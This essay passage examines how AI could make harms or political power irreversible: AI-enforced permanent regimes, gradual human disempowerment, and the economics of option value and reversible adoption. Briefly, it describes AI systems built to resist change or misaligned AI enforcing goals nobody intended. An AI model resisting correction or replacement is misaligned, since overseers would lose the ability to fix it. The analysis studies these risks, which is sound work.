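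Storage is the easiest part of this plan. A computer can copy a file exactly, whereas a tradition changes a little each time parents pass it on. If one copy is corrupted, comparing it with the others reveals the error. Suppose ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in any year, and the surviving sites replace lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 100 billion billion. But a war or a hidden flaw could destroy all ten at once. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000 a year, the file survives for 10,000 years on average, which is much longer than any constitution has lasted but far from permanent. Building more sites would not raise that average.

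AI would bring a bigger change in enforcement. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, take bribes or join a rebellion. Replacing them with loyal machines would remove that danger. Death would also no longer have to end a ruler's hold on power. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A government might even design future beings to approve of its rule, so it would not need to spy on them.

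No political order has lasted, which gives us little reason to expect the next one to. MacAskill replies that past change had causes, such as death, new technology and foreign rivals, and that a sufficiently advanced government could remove them. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

Whether a regime could stay in power permanently depends on how its risk of being overthrown changes over time. Suppose a regime has a 5% chance of falling each year. It has an even chance of lasting 14 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 100. But if it uses its time in power to improve its control, and the yearly risk shrinks by a tenth every year, it has a 60% chance of never falling. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill calls this pattern "lock-in escape velocity", because a short period of entrenched power can turn into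 a longer one.

The calculation also shows that a regime can last forever only if its yearly risk of falling keeps shrinking. If the risk stopped shrinking at 0.1% a year, the regime would have an even chance of falling within the following 700 years, and would almost certainly fall in the end. MacAskill is not confident that the technologies he describes will arrive, but he thinks they are likely enough to deserve attention. The blog Cold Takes, which has also predicted societies that stay stable for billions of years, lists the idea among the weakest points of its argument and calls its account of it "pretty hand-wavy".

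The plan also depends on giving a very capable AI exactly the goals its makers intend, which nobody has yet shown they can do. If a government got this slightly wrong, the AI might enforce its constitution in ways the government never wanted, and the wrong goals could be just as hard to remove as the intended ones. The ghosts of Madison and Hamilton would also have trouble with cases they had never imagined, such as who owns a radio frequency. An original AGI reloaded after 5,000 years would face the same problem, and its answers could change the society's direction even though its goals had stayed the same.

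MacAskill uses "lock-in" more broadly than most people. He includes cases where the rulers could change course at any time but never do. He also includes societies that keep changing, if an early event has settled which outcomes remain likely. For example, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China might each pass through many forms of government and still end up in different places. This definition suits his purpose of predicting the distant future, but it covers much more than states nobody can escape.

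### Losing influence little by little

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary competition could cause an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no dictator plans it. They argue that these institutions have served people fairly well partly because companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles a few at a time, each replacement may save money, but together they leave institutions with less reason to do what people want.

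If AI does most of a country's work, people could lose the leverage that strikes give them. When human workers do 90% of the work and half of them walk out, 45% of the work stops. If they do only 4%, the same strike stops 2%, and the government can ignore it. The workers may still have the vote, but they would rely on officials, courts and news services to turn their votes into action, and those would also run on AI.

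In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, the loss might be so hard to reverse because people who want to reduce the role of AI have already lost the income, skills and bargaining power they would need to do it. Reversal may take no more resources than before, but no one would have them. By contrast, when the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it could order its staff to switch, and rival companies wanted its business.

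*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is a weakness, because people who saw their influence shrinking could strike, vote or pass laws before they lost it. Whether they succeeded would depend partly on how fast the change came.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between the invention of a method, its use in products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and then adapt their work to them. Language models are an invention, a program that helps people write code is a product, and a company reorganising itself around such programs is an example of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to take decades, because organisations change slowly however quickly models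 improve. That would give governments, courts and unions time to notice problems and correct them, as they did with earlier technologies.

The reply *AI is not normal technology* objects that impacts may be gradual only at first, so a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. Its author thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, but for the opposite reason. He or she argues that AI is so unusual that countries must not slow down their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks.

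The faster people lose influence to AI, the less time they have to act. Suppose they can pass and enforce a major reform as long as they keep at least a quarter of their present influence, and that the reform takes 15 years from the first signs of trouble. If their influence halves every 20 years, they have 40 years, but if it halves every five, they have only ten and the reform comes too late. Slow diffusion of AI therefore makes correction much more likely, but people still have to use the time. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, and a decline that takes two generations could be harder to notice than one that takes ten years.

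Governments can still intervene. In June 2026, a single order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone. That is good evidence of states' power over AI companies today, but weaker evidence of citizens' power over states, which is the power Kulveit and colleagues expect to fade. Researchers could track citizens' power by recording how often limits on AI that most voters support become law, and how long companies and agencies take to comply. If the share that became law fell and the delays grew in many countries over ten years, the opportunity for reform would be shrinking.

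### Opponents, refuges and turnover

Past dictatorships have ended in ways that AI might block. Some were defeated by a capable opponent, as Nazi Germany was by the Allied armies. Others fell because their people had somewhere else to go. In 1989, East Germans began leaving in large numbers through Hungary, and within a few months their government opened the Berlin Wall. Others ended because the ruler died. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death.

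Closing one of these exits makes a regime last longer, but not forever. Suppose the 5% yearly risk in the earlier example consists of 2% from opponents, 1% from free countries elsewhere, and 2% from the death of rulers. A regime that used loyal robots to defeat every opponent and kept its ruler alive indefinitely would still face a 1% risk each year, which gives it an even chance of falling within 69 years. To become permanent, it would have to close all three exits and keep them closed.

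Refuges may be the hardest to eliminate, because that would take either a world government or every country ending up the same way. Gradual disempowerment could lead every country to the same outcome. A country that kept people in most jobs would preserve their influence and could show others how to recover it, but it might lose trade to countries that had automated everything and fall behind them militarily. If competition forced every country to automate too, no refuge would be left, even though nobody had conquered the world.

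Like rulers, AI systems get replaced. Each time a government replaces the model that runs its police, someone has to decide what the new one should value, and so has a chance to change course. An AI that accepts human oversight, as Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude, preserves that chance, but one built to resist any change would remove it.

Even if all three exits closed, the result might not be irreversible in the strict sense. If only an immortal dictator could dissolve his regime, and he never will, the regime is irreversible in practice. The difference hardly matters to his subjects, who can do nothing to end it. A constitution that nobody could amend, including the people who wrote it, would come much closer to the strict definition because no one could choose to end it, although it could still end through a flaw or an accident.

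Each way of undoing a lock-in of values or power is therefore worth protecting, even if the others seem secure. A country could require human commanders at every level of its army and police, so that officers can still refuse an order. It could also give every AI system with official powers an expiry date, after which the system stops working unless an elected parliament renews it. An expiry date is useful only while someone can enforce it, so parliament would have to set it before handing over the powers.

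## How much is it worth paying to avoid a harm that could be undone?

Precautions such as expiry dates and human commanders cost money every year, even if the AI systems never go wrong. Whether a precaution is worth the money depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how much it would cost to undo. Economists worked out the basic reasoning in the 1970s, using forests and roads as examples.

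### Waiting to learn what a forest is worth

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, reduces Arrow and Fisher's argument to a choice over two periods. Logging the redwood forest in their example now would earn 3 in the first period and 5 in the second. If the authorities leave it standing, it earns nothing in the first period, and in the second it is worth either 12 or 2 to the public, with equal chances.

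If the authorities will never learn whether the forest is worth 12 or 2, they should log it now, because logging earns 8 and preserving the forest throughout is worth 7 on average. If they will learn by the second period, they should wait, because they can then keep a forest worth 12 or log one worth 2 and earn 5. Waiting is then worth 8.5 on average. The prospect of learning raises the value of preserving the forest at first from 7 to 8.5, and the difference of 1.5 is the option value.

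In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the principle that people who expect to learn more should make fewer irreversible decisions in the meantime.

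The argument depends on the information arriving. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying, so a delay in which nobody learns anything has no option value. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that waiting often reduces the total benefit and sometimes means missing the opportunity. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the authorities did with the forest. The advice can change if people learn about a technology mainly by using it.

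Sunstein turns the argument into a rule for governments, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. If a government faces a possible irreversible loss and doesn't know how likely it is or when it would come, it should be willing to pay the option value to keep its choices open. This is more useful than an instruction to be careful, because the government can also use it to judge when a precaution costs too much. But someone has to estimate the option value, which depends heavily on what it would cost to undo the harm.

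### A health service that could wait a year

Suppose a national health service can start using an AI tool this year or wait for the results of a trial in another country, due next year. Starting now would earn it an extra 10 million, but there is a 20% chance that the tool will later cause harm costing 200 million. The trial will show for certain whether the tool would cause this harm, and waiting costs only the 10 million.

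If the harm appears, the health service will undo it only if that costs less than living with it. Its loss is therefore the reversal cost or 200 million, whichever is smaller. In millions, waiting is better when

0.2 × min(reversal cost, 200) > 10

| Reversal cost (millions) | Loss if the harm appears | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 4 | Adopt now |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | No difference |
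| 60 | 60 | 12 | Wait |
| 300 | 200 | 40 | Wait |
| Strictly irreversible | 200 | 40 | Wait |

The break-even reversal cost is 50 million, the gain from adopting early divided by the probability of harm. If an adviser calls the harm irreversible when the health service could undo it for 20 million, she puts the expected loss at 40 million instead of 4 million. If the health service then delays, it gives up a gain of 10 million to avoid an expected loss of 4 million.

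If reversing the harm would cost more than 200 million, the health service would never pay to do it, so its decision is the same as if the harm were irreversible. Cutting the reversal cost from 300 million to 250 million therefore wouldn't affect the decision, but cutting it from 60 million to 40 million would make it better to adopt now.

Permanence alone doesn't justify waiting. If the chance of harm were 4% instead of 20%, the expected loss from a strictly irreversible harm would be 8 million, and the health service should still adopt the tool this year.

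The health service may not know whether it could undo the harm. If it waits when the harm would have cost 20 million to reverse, it loses 6 million on average. If it adopts when the harm would have been permanent, it loses 30 million on average. It should therefore wait if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the harm, if it came, would be permanent. This fits a more general result in Mäler's paper that the best amount of development shrinks as the probability of irreversibility rises, even if nobody expects to learn anything more.

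A less reliable trial makes waiting less attractive. If the trial would detect the harm only half the time, the health service would still adopt the tool in half of the bad cases. Waiting would avoid only half of the expected loss, and the break-even reversal cost would double to 100 million. If the harm were strictly irreversible, waiting would still be worth it, because it would avoid an expected loss of 20 million.

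Waiting can also involve spending that nobody can recover. The OECD gives the example of investment in fishing fleets, which are hard to use for anything else. If the health service had to spend 6 million on machines that it would scrap once it adopted the tool, waiting would cost 16 million and the break-even reversal cost would rise to 80 million. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* weighs both kinds of irreversibility. Cutting emissions too slowly may force drastic cuts later, while cutting them too fast may waste investment. In its model, cutting too slowly was usually the greater danger. The option value of a cautious policy was about half of the opportunity cost, so leaving it out would noticeably distort the decision.

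### Does expecting to learn always justify caution?

The health service must either adopt the tool or wait. Mäler shows that in all-or-nothing choices like this, the prospect of better information never makes an irreversible step more attractive. But it can when people have to decide how much of something to do, which is often the case.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked whether economics supports the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective protection against serious environmental damage. They imagined a substance that people enjoy using now but that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much has built up. They wanted to know whether people should use less of it today if they expect scientists to learn more about the danger.

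Better information will help people choose the right amount to use later, so they can expect to be better off and have less reason to hold back now. But their future will also vary more, because they will use a lot more or a lot less depending on what the scientists find. People who like to save for an uncertain future will therefore hold back now.

If the damage can take only two levels, the second effect is larger whenever people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how strongly people want to save more when the future becomes riskier. In the most common model of preferences, the condition holds when relative risk aversion is below 1, which means that if someone's income doubled, an extra pound would still be worth more than half as much to her as before. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, so the evidence doesn't settle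 whether people meet the condition.

Gollier and colleagues also simulated the choice. They started with even odds between high and low toxicity and assumed people expected a research result that would shift the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. With relative risk aversion of 0.5, this prospect reduced the best amount to use today from 10 units to 4. When people also couldn't remove any of the substance once they had used it, the best amount fell below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, however, the prospect of information raised the best amount to use today if people could remove the substance later. Being unable to remove it lowered the best amount, and the combined effect was sometimes an increase and sometimes a decrease.

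In this model, irreversibility always favours caution, but the benefit of adapting later can outweigh this effect. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes that the option-value argument for precaution has "a weak economic basis" because of these other effects. By contrast, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

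In AI policy, the simple calculation is therefore most reliable for decisions such as whether to publish a model's weights this year. It is less reliable for deciding how much of a country's work to hand over to AI, because the harm may build up with use and people can later adjust how much they hand over. In that case, a minister should compare the costs of particular limits instead of assuming that future research justifies a stricter one.

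### A decade, a century or forever

The harm worth 200 million could be a loss of 10 million a year that never ends. Economists usually count future losses for less than present ones, which they call discounting. At a discount rate of 5%, a loss of 100 a year from now counts as about 95 today. If a harm causes a steady loss of *L* a year for *T* years and the discount rate is *r*, its present value is

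(*L*/*r*) × (1 − e<sup>−*rT*</sup>)

With a loss of 10 million a year, this gives the following values in millions:

| Discount rate | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79 | 199 | 200 |
| 1% | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

At a discount rate of 5%, avoiding a permanent loss is worth about two and a half times as much as avoiding one that lasts ten years, but hardly more than avoiding one that lasts a century. Losses after the first hundred years add little more than 1 million to the total at 5%, compared with 368 million at 1%. An official who discounts at 5% therefore has almost no reason to care whether a harm lasts for a hundred years or forever, while one who discounts at 1% has a good reason to find out.

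Someone might not discount the future at all because she thinks harming a person is just as bad if that person hasn't been born yet. To her, a harm that lasts a century costs 1,000 million, but a permanent one costs that much every century, so the total has no limit. Taken literally, this would mean that even a tiny chance of permanent harm justified a precaution at any cost.

She can avoid that conclusion by allowing for the chance that the harm will end for some other reason, such as the discovery of a remedy. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the harm lasts 1,000 years on average and costs 10,000 million in total, which is finite but still about ten times the cost of a harm that ends after a century. If she thinks nobody will ever be able to end the harm, as with human extinction, she has to estimate how long people would otherwise have survived.

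The health service's decision depends little on this disagreement. If the harm would fade by itself and nobody could speed that up, a 20% chance of it would justify a year's delay as long as the harm lasted more than about six years at a 5% discount rate, or five years without discounting. These recovery times are short enough that what happens in the next century can't change the answer.

The disagreement matters more when the harm is unlikely. Suppose the chance of harm is 1.5%. At a 5% discount rate, the expected loss is about 3 million whether the harm lasts a century or forever, so the health service should adopt the tool now. At a 1% discount rate, the expected loss is 9.5 million if the harm lasts a century, and the health service should still adopt the tool. If the harm is permanent, the expected loss is 15 million and it should wait. Calling a harm irreversible when it would last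 only a century could therefore lead someone who cares about the distant future to make the wrong choice.

Slow recovery can also make a cheap remedy expensive. Suppose the health service can undo the harm for 20 million, but the remedy takes four years to work and the loss of 10 million a year continues until then. Discounted at 5%, those four years of losses add 36 million. That brings the full cost of reversal to 56 million, above the break-even of 50 million, so the health service should wait. If it had counted only the price of the remedy, it would have adopted the tool.

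### Leaving a margin before a threshold

With hysteresis, removing the cause of a harm doesn't bring back the old state, so the reversal cost has to include rebuilding. The health service might be able to switch the tool off for 20 million. But if hospitals have stopped training radiologists by then, restarting training might cost another 40 million. The total of 60 million gives an expected loss of 12 million, so the health service should wait. Someone who counted only the cost of switching the tool off would put the expected loss at 4 million and recommend adopting it now.

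Even after adopting the tool, the health service may be able to avoid a collapse in training. Suppose that training collapses once the share of scans the tool reads by itself reaches a threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 60% and 80%. Each percentage point above 60% earns 1 million. One region stops at 60%. Another stops only when its training collapses, which happens at 70% on average. On average, the second region earns 10 million more than the first but then spends 60 million on recovery, so it ends up 50 million worse off.

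Going even one point above 60% would be a bad bet, since it earns 1 million and has a 5% chance of costing 60 million. If recovery cost only 5 million, though, the region that carried on would do better. The right margin therefore depends on both the cost of reversal and where the threshold might be. A promise to stop is also less useful if the signs of collapse appear late. Hospitals might not notice a shortage of radiologists until several years after trainees stopped applying, and by then the tool might be reading 80% of the scans.

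The people in charge may also be tempted to go further than they planned. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Guillouet and Martimort (2020) prove that when decision-makers are unlikely to pass a tipping point early on, the best policy is a precautionary limit set at the start, because they would otherwise expand too quickly. For the health service, this supports writing a cap into the rules before hospitals buy the tool, instead of asking each new minister to decide when to stop.

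### Choosing a measure for each condition

The best precaution depends on what makes the harm hard to undo. A delay, for example, is worth paying for only against some harms.

| Condition | Measure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly irreversible | Delay or ban | To avoid the act until people know enough, or altogether |
| Hysteresis | Monitoring, with a limit below the threshold | To stop before recovery requires rebuilding |
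| Switching cost | Portability and reserves | To make leaving cheaper before anyone needs to leave |
| Slow recovery | Funded recovery | To start repairs early and help people in the meantime |

A delay makes sense if the trial will provide useful information before the health service has to choose. If no trial is planned or likely, the service must decide with what it already knows. With a strictly irreversible harm, the expected loss is 40 million, so the service should reject the tool if its lifetime benefits would be 30 million and adopt it if they would be 100 million. Waiting a year without a study would only postpone that choice, and would lose 10 million if the service then adopted the tool.

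Monitoring a threshold requires measuring something that changes before the harm occurs. Counting the radiologists who retire each year would give a warning too late, but counting the trainees who can read a scan unaided might give several years' warning. The health service would also need to decide in advance how few such trainees there must be before it cuts the tool's use, since people who benefit from the tool will find reasons to wait for more data.

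Portability lets a customer take its data and instructions to another supplier, and a reserve could be a second model or a group of staff who can take over. Suppose these measures would reduce the health service's reversal cost from 60 million to 40 million. Its expected loss would fall from 12 million to 8 million, and adopting now would leave it 2 million better off than waiting, so it should pay up to 2 million for them before it adopts the tool. If it has already adopted the tool, they are worth up to 4 million, because it can no longer choose to wait.

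When recovery is slow, money matters most at the beginning. In the example where the remedy costs 20 million and takes four years, a fund set aside in advance might pay for more staff and cut the time to two years. Losses during recovery would then fall from 36 million to 19 million. If the remedy still cost 20 million, the full reversal cost would be 39 million, which is low enough for the health service to adopt the tool now. The fund could also pay for extra patient care during the repairs.

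A fund can also prevent a harm that is cheap to repair from becoming practically irreversible because nobody will pay for the repair. The company that sold the tool may be bankrupt, and the hospitals that saved money with it may not be the ones where patients suffered. If nobody pays the 20 million for the repair, the harm costs 200 million. The health service could require the company to deposit 20 million before selling the tool and return the money if no harm appeared. Once the tool is in use, a deposit that guarantees the repair reduces the expected loss from 40 million to 4 million.

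## When does the chance of reversal favour adopting sooner?

The health service could wait a year because another country was running a trial of the tool. If every country waited for someone else's trial, nobody would find out whether it was harmful. Economists who have modelled how fast a society should adopt AI give conflicting advice, largely because they disagree about whether people can discover AI's harms without using it.

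### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many sectors that all start with an old technology. A new technology improves faster but has a probability *μ* of causing a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ* per year, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. Each sector using it at that point has a probability *η* of being unable to switch back, in which case the damage is permanent.

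Every quiet year makes a disaster less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start *μ* at 20% and set *λ* at 5% a year, so *μ* falls to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology once

*αQ*<sub>N</sub> − *Q*<sub>O</sub> > *μλη* × [*Q*<sub>O</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>O</sub>) + (*h* − *α*)*Q*<sub>N</sub>/(*ρ* − *g*<sub>N</sub>)]

The left side is this year's gain, where *αQ*<sub>N</sub> is the sector's output with the new technology and *Q*<sub>O</sub> is its output with the old one. The bracket is the present value of what the sector would lose if it were stuck with the new technology for ever. That loss is the old output it gives up plus the yearly damage, *hQ*<sub>N</sub>, minus what the new technology produces. The discount rate is *ρ*, and the two *g*s are the technologies' growth rates.

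If every sector can switch back, *η* is zero. Because *η* multiplies the whole bracket, the case for caution then disappears, and a sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, however likely a disaster is. The model assumes that a sector able to switch back does so immediately and for free.

For example, suppose the new technology produces 1.5 a year and the old one 1, and a disaster would cause damage worth three times the new technology's output. With the paper's growth rates of 2% for the old technology and 2.6% for the new one, and its discount rate of 4%, the bracket is 264. If *η* is 0.5, the expected loss is 1.32 a year against a gain of 0.5, so the sector should wait. If *η* is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.26, so it should adopt now.

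Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values in their model. For illustration, they set *η* at 0.5, and the best plan then takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. Solving their equation with *η* at 0.1 gives about 22 years. They also find that if the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. This holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces; if the damage is smaller, faster growth favours more adoption.

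### Could schools stop using chatbots?

As an example of irreversibility, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once secondary schools use tools like ChatGPT, it "may be impossible to roll back their use", even if the tools clearly harm learning. But schools can remove a chatbot from lessons at a switching cost, as Sweden is now doing with screens.

Homework is harder to change because pupils can use a chatbot at home, and a pupil who gives it up alone may get lower marks than her classmates. An education ministry could weaken this lock-in by basing marks on supervised exams. Some of the harm to pupils who leave school before the change would be permanent. In the model, every later generation suffers the same harm when a sector can't switch back, but that doesn't follow here.

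If the imaginary sector could switch back after ten years, only the first ten years of losses would count, and the bracket would fall from 264 to 37. With *η* still at 0.5, the expected loss would be 0.19 a year, well below the gain of 0.5, so the sector should adopt now. Waiting would be better only if switching back took more than about 32 years. Replacing "impossible to roll back" with "ten years to roll back" can therefore reverse the advice, although these numbers are not estimates for real schools.

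### If only use reveals the harm

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice also changes if people learn about harms only by using AI. He calls learning that doesn't require putting the technology into general use "lab learning". Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong doses, but it's harder to test there how a generation of pupils will behave once they all have chatbots.

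Gans's 2024 draft sets out a model with two periods. In the first, society adopts AI to some degree between 0 (not at all) and 1 (fully). If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the degree of adoption, so full adoption is certain to reveal the harm.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and there is a 30% chance that the technology is harmful, in which case full adoption also causes damage of 4 in each period. The second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. On average, full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2 per period, so a society that could never learn whether the technology is harmful should not adopt it.

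If adoption is reversible, society still expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But if the technology proves harmful it can stop, and if it proves harmless, which has a 70% chance, it earns 1 in the second period. The total is

−0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = +0.43

The expected loss in the first period is the price of finding out, and it's worth paying. If adoption is irreversible, society learns the same thing but can't act on it, and expects to lose 0.2 again:

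−0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.38

In the irreversible case, adopting the technology more cautiously doesn't help enough to make adoption worthwhile. The best degree of adoption above zero, about 0.38, is still worth −0.07, so society should not adopt at all.

Irreversibility is also a reason for people who think harm is unlikely to favour slower adoption. If the chance of harm were 20% and society could never undo adoption, adopting fully at once would still be worth 0.38. But starting at an adoption level of about 0.69 and moving to full adoption only if no harm appeared would be worth 0.43. If adoption were reversible, society should adopt fully at once, which would be worth 0.92.

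Reversible adoption is worthwhile at a higher risk than irreversible adoption. In symbols, with benefit *b*, damage *d*, discount factor *δ* and chance of harm *μ*, full reversible adoption is worth *b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*. This is positive if

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b*/(*d* + *δb*)

With the numbers above, the limit is about 39%. If adoption is irreversible, some adoption is worthwhile only up to a risk of about 29%, compared with 25% if society can't learn at all. Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the formula, which would raise the limit from 39% to 61%. This seems to be an error, because his payoff for full adoption is already negative (−0.55) at a 50% risk. It is therefore safer to derive the formula from the payoff.

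### When going back costs something

In most real cases, going back is neither free nor impossible. Suppose society can withdraw a harmful technology at the start of the second period for a cost *c*. If it keeps the technology, it loses 3, the damage of 4 minus the benefit of 1, so it will pay *c* only if that is less than 3. There is a 30% chance of facing this choice, and the second period counts for 0.9, so each unit of *c* reduces the value of early adoption by 0.27:

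value = 0.43 − 0.27 × min(*c*, 3)

| Cost of reversal, *c* | Value of full early adoption |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.43 |
| 1 | +0.16 |
| 1.6 | about 0 |
| 2 | −0.11 |
| 3 or more | −0.38 |

Early adoption is worthwhile until the cost of withdrawal, *c*, reaches about 1.6, which is more than the technology earns in a whole period. If withdrawal would cost 1, calling the harm irreversible would lead society to give up a worthwhile technology. At a cost of 3 or more, the harm is practically irreversible.

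If *c* is 2, society should pay up to 0.16 in advance to cut it to 1. In the newspaper-style commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends finding ways to make AI adoption more reversible. His draft also suggests funding several different AI designs, including unpopular ones, so that a regulator who discovers a harm has an alternative to switch to.

### Harms that appear too late

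Gans's argument for moving faster depends on discovering the harm before the second period. If full adoption reveals a harm in time only with probability *q*, and *c* is below 3, the value becomes

value = −0.38 + 0.27 × *q* × (3 − *c*)

Even if withdrawal is free, early adoption is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds about 47%. If *q* is 70%, the highest acceptable reversal cost falls from 1.6 to about 1. Regulators therefore need to know both how likely they are to notice a harm and how much it would cost to undo.

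Some harms take a long time to appear, even when millions of people use a product. Gans's own examples are leaded petrol, which poisoned people, and chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerator chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning through use with learning through waiting, and point out that a side effect may become visible only with time. If a harm takes ten years to develop, giving the technology to ten times as many people in the first year mostly means that ten times as many people are harmed.

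Late harms can also create false confidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a tool is harmful, and a regulator believes that, if it is, the harm has a 10% chance of appearing each year. After five years without trouble, she would lower her estimate to about 20%, which is below the 25% threshold at which adoption is worthwhile even without further learning. But if the harm can't appear before the tenth year, those five years are no evidence of safety, and her estimate should still be 30%. An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), warns of this growing optimism when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology. It recommends a hard limit on use to guard against it.

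The cost of reversal may also rise while people wait for evidence. Gans gives the example of social media, which is so widespread that regulators have no simple remedy for the harm many people now fear it does to children's mental health. Suppose that in his model *c* rises in proportion to adoption, from 0 when hardly anyone uses the technology to 3 when everyone does. Full adoption would then be worth −0.38, but starting at about half would be worth +0.02. Partial adoption can therefore be worthwhile even when full adoption would be practically irreversible, although the benefit in this example is small.

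Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a cap on how far a technology can expand in each period, which regulators would raise or hold as evidence comes in. They assume that expansion can't be undone, and that the company in charge cares less than the public about the harm or gains more from success. They prove that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows. The cap doesn't stop the company from slowing down if it finds a problem. To set the cap, the regulator still needs some idea of how likely and how serious the harm is.

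### Trials small enough to undo

Gans recommends small experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. But in his own model, small trials are almost useless. A trial at a tenth of full scale has only a 10% chance of revealing an existing harm. If it finds nothing, the estimated risk falls only from 30% to 28%, which is still too high to justify adoption.

That assumption is too pessimistic for harms to individuals, because the chance of seeing one depends on the number of people in the trial, not their share of the population. If a medical tool seriously harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such case, even in a country of 60 million. Doctors still have to recognise that the tool caused the harm. The assumption is more realistic for harms that appear only with widespread use. A few fund managers using the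 same AI won't destabilise a market, and one hospital that stops training radiologists can hire from the others.

A small trial that detects harms well can be better than immediate full adoption. Suppose a trial at 5% of full scale has a 90% chance of revealing a harm. With the original 30% risk, running the trial first is worth 0.54, compared with 0.43 for immediate full adoption with free reversal. The trial would still be worth 0.50 if the places in it could never reverse adoption. If the risk were low enough that immediate adoption had a positive expected value in the first period, running the trial first would delay most of that benefit.

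Regulators already run supervised trials called regulatory sandboxes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority started the first in 2016, letting financial companies test products with temporary relief from some rules, and more than 70 jurisdictions had them by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). For AI, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system publicly or withdraw it. Acemoglu and Lensman use "sandbox" for a different policy, which lets sectors with little potential for harm adopt the technology freely but makes the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

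*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a similar choice for a company that can install an AI system, run a pilot or wait. If the company abandons the pilot, it loses only what the pilot cost. The pilot is better than waiting if what the company learns is worth more than that cost, however uncertain the technology's future is. Tewari is a venture capital investor, and his results come from a model rather than from observing companies.

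A trial remains reversible only if somebody maintains the old way of working. A hospital testing an AI tool could keep its existing equipment, have some doctors continue without the tool, and set an end date for its use. Otherwise, the hospital could grow more dependent on the tool over a five-year trial. For a harm that develops slowly, the hospital could keep following the early users for years before other hospitals adopt the tool.

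### Waiting can do permanent harm too

Deaths caused by delaying a useful technology are as irreversible as deaths caused by a harmful one. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra and Groves of the think tank RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. They found that introducing the cars earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

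Whether to adopt a new driving system before testing is complete depends partly on how quickly the authorities could remove a harmful one. US roads killed about 35,200 people in a year in the mid-2010s. Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of preventing a tenth of those deaths and a 20% chance of causing a tenth more, and one year of testing away from public roads would show which. Waiting for the test would lead to an expected 2,816 avoidable deaths. Adopting immediately would lead to an expected 704 additional deaths for each year that a harmful system stayed in use. If the authorities could remove it within a year, they should adopt it now. If removal would take ten years, the expected toll would be 7,040 deaths, and they should wait. The two options break even if removal takes four years, even though every death under either option is permanent.

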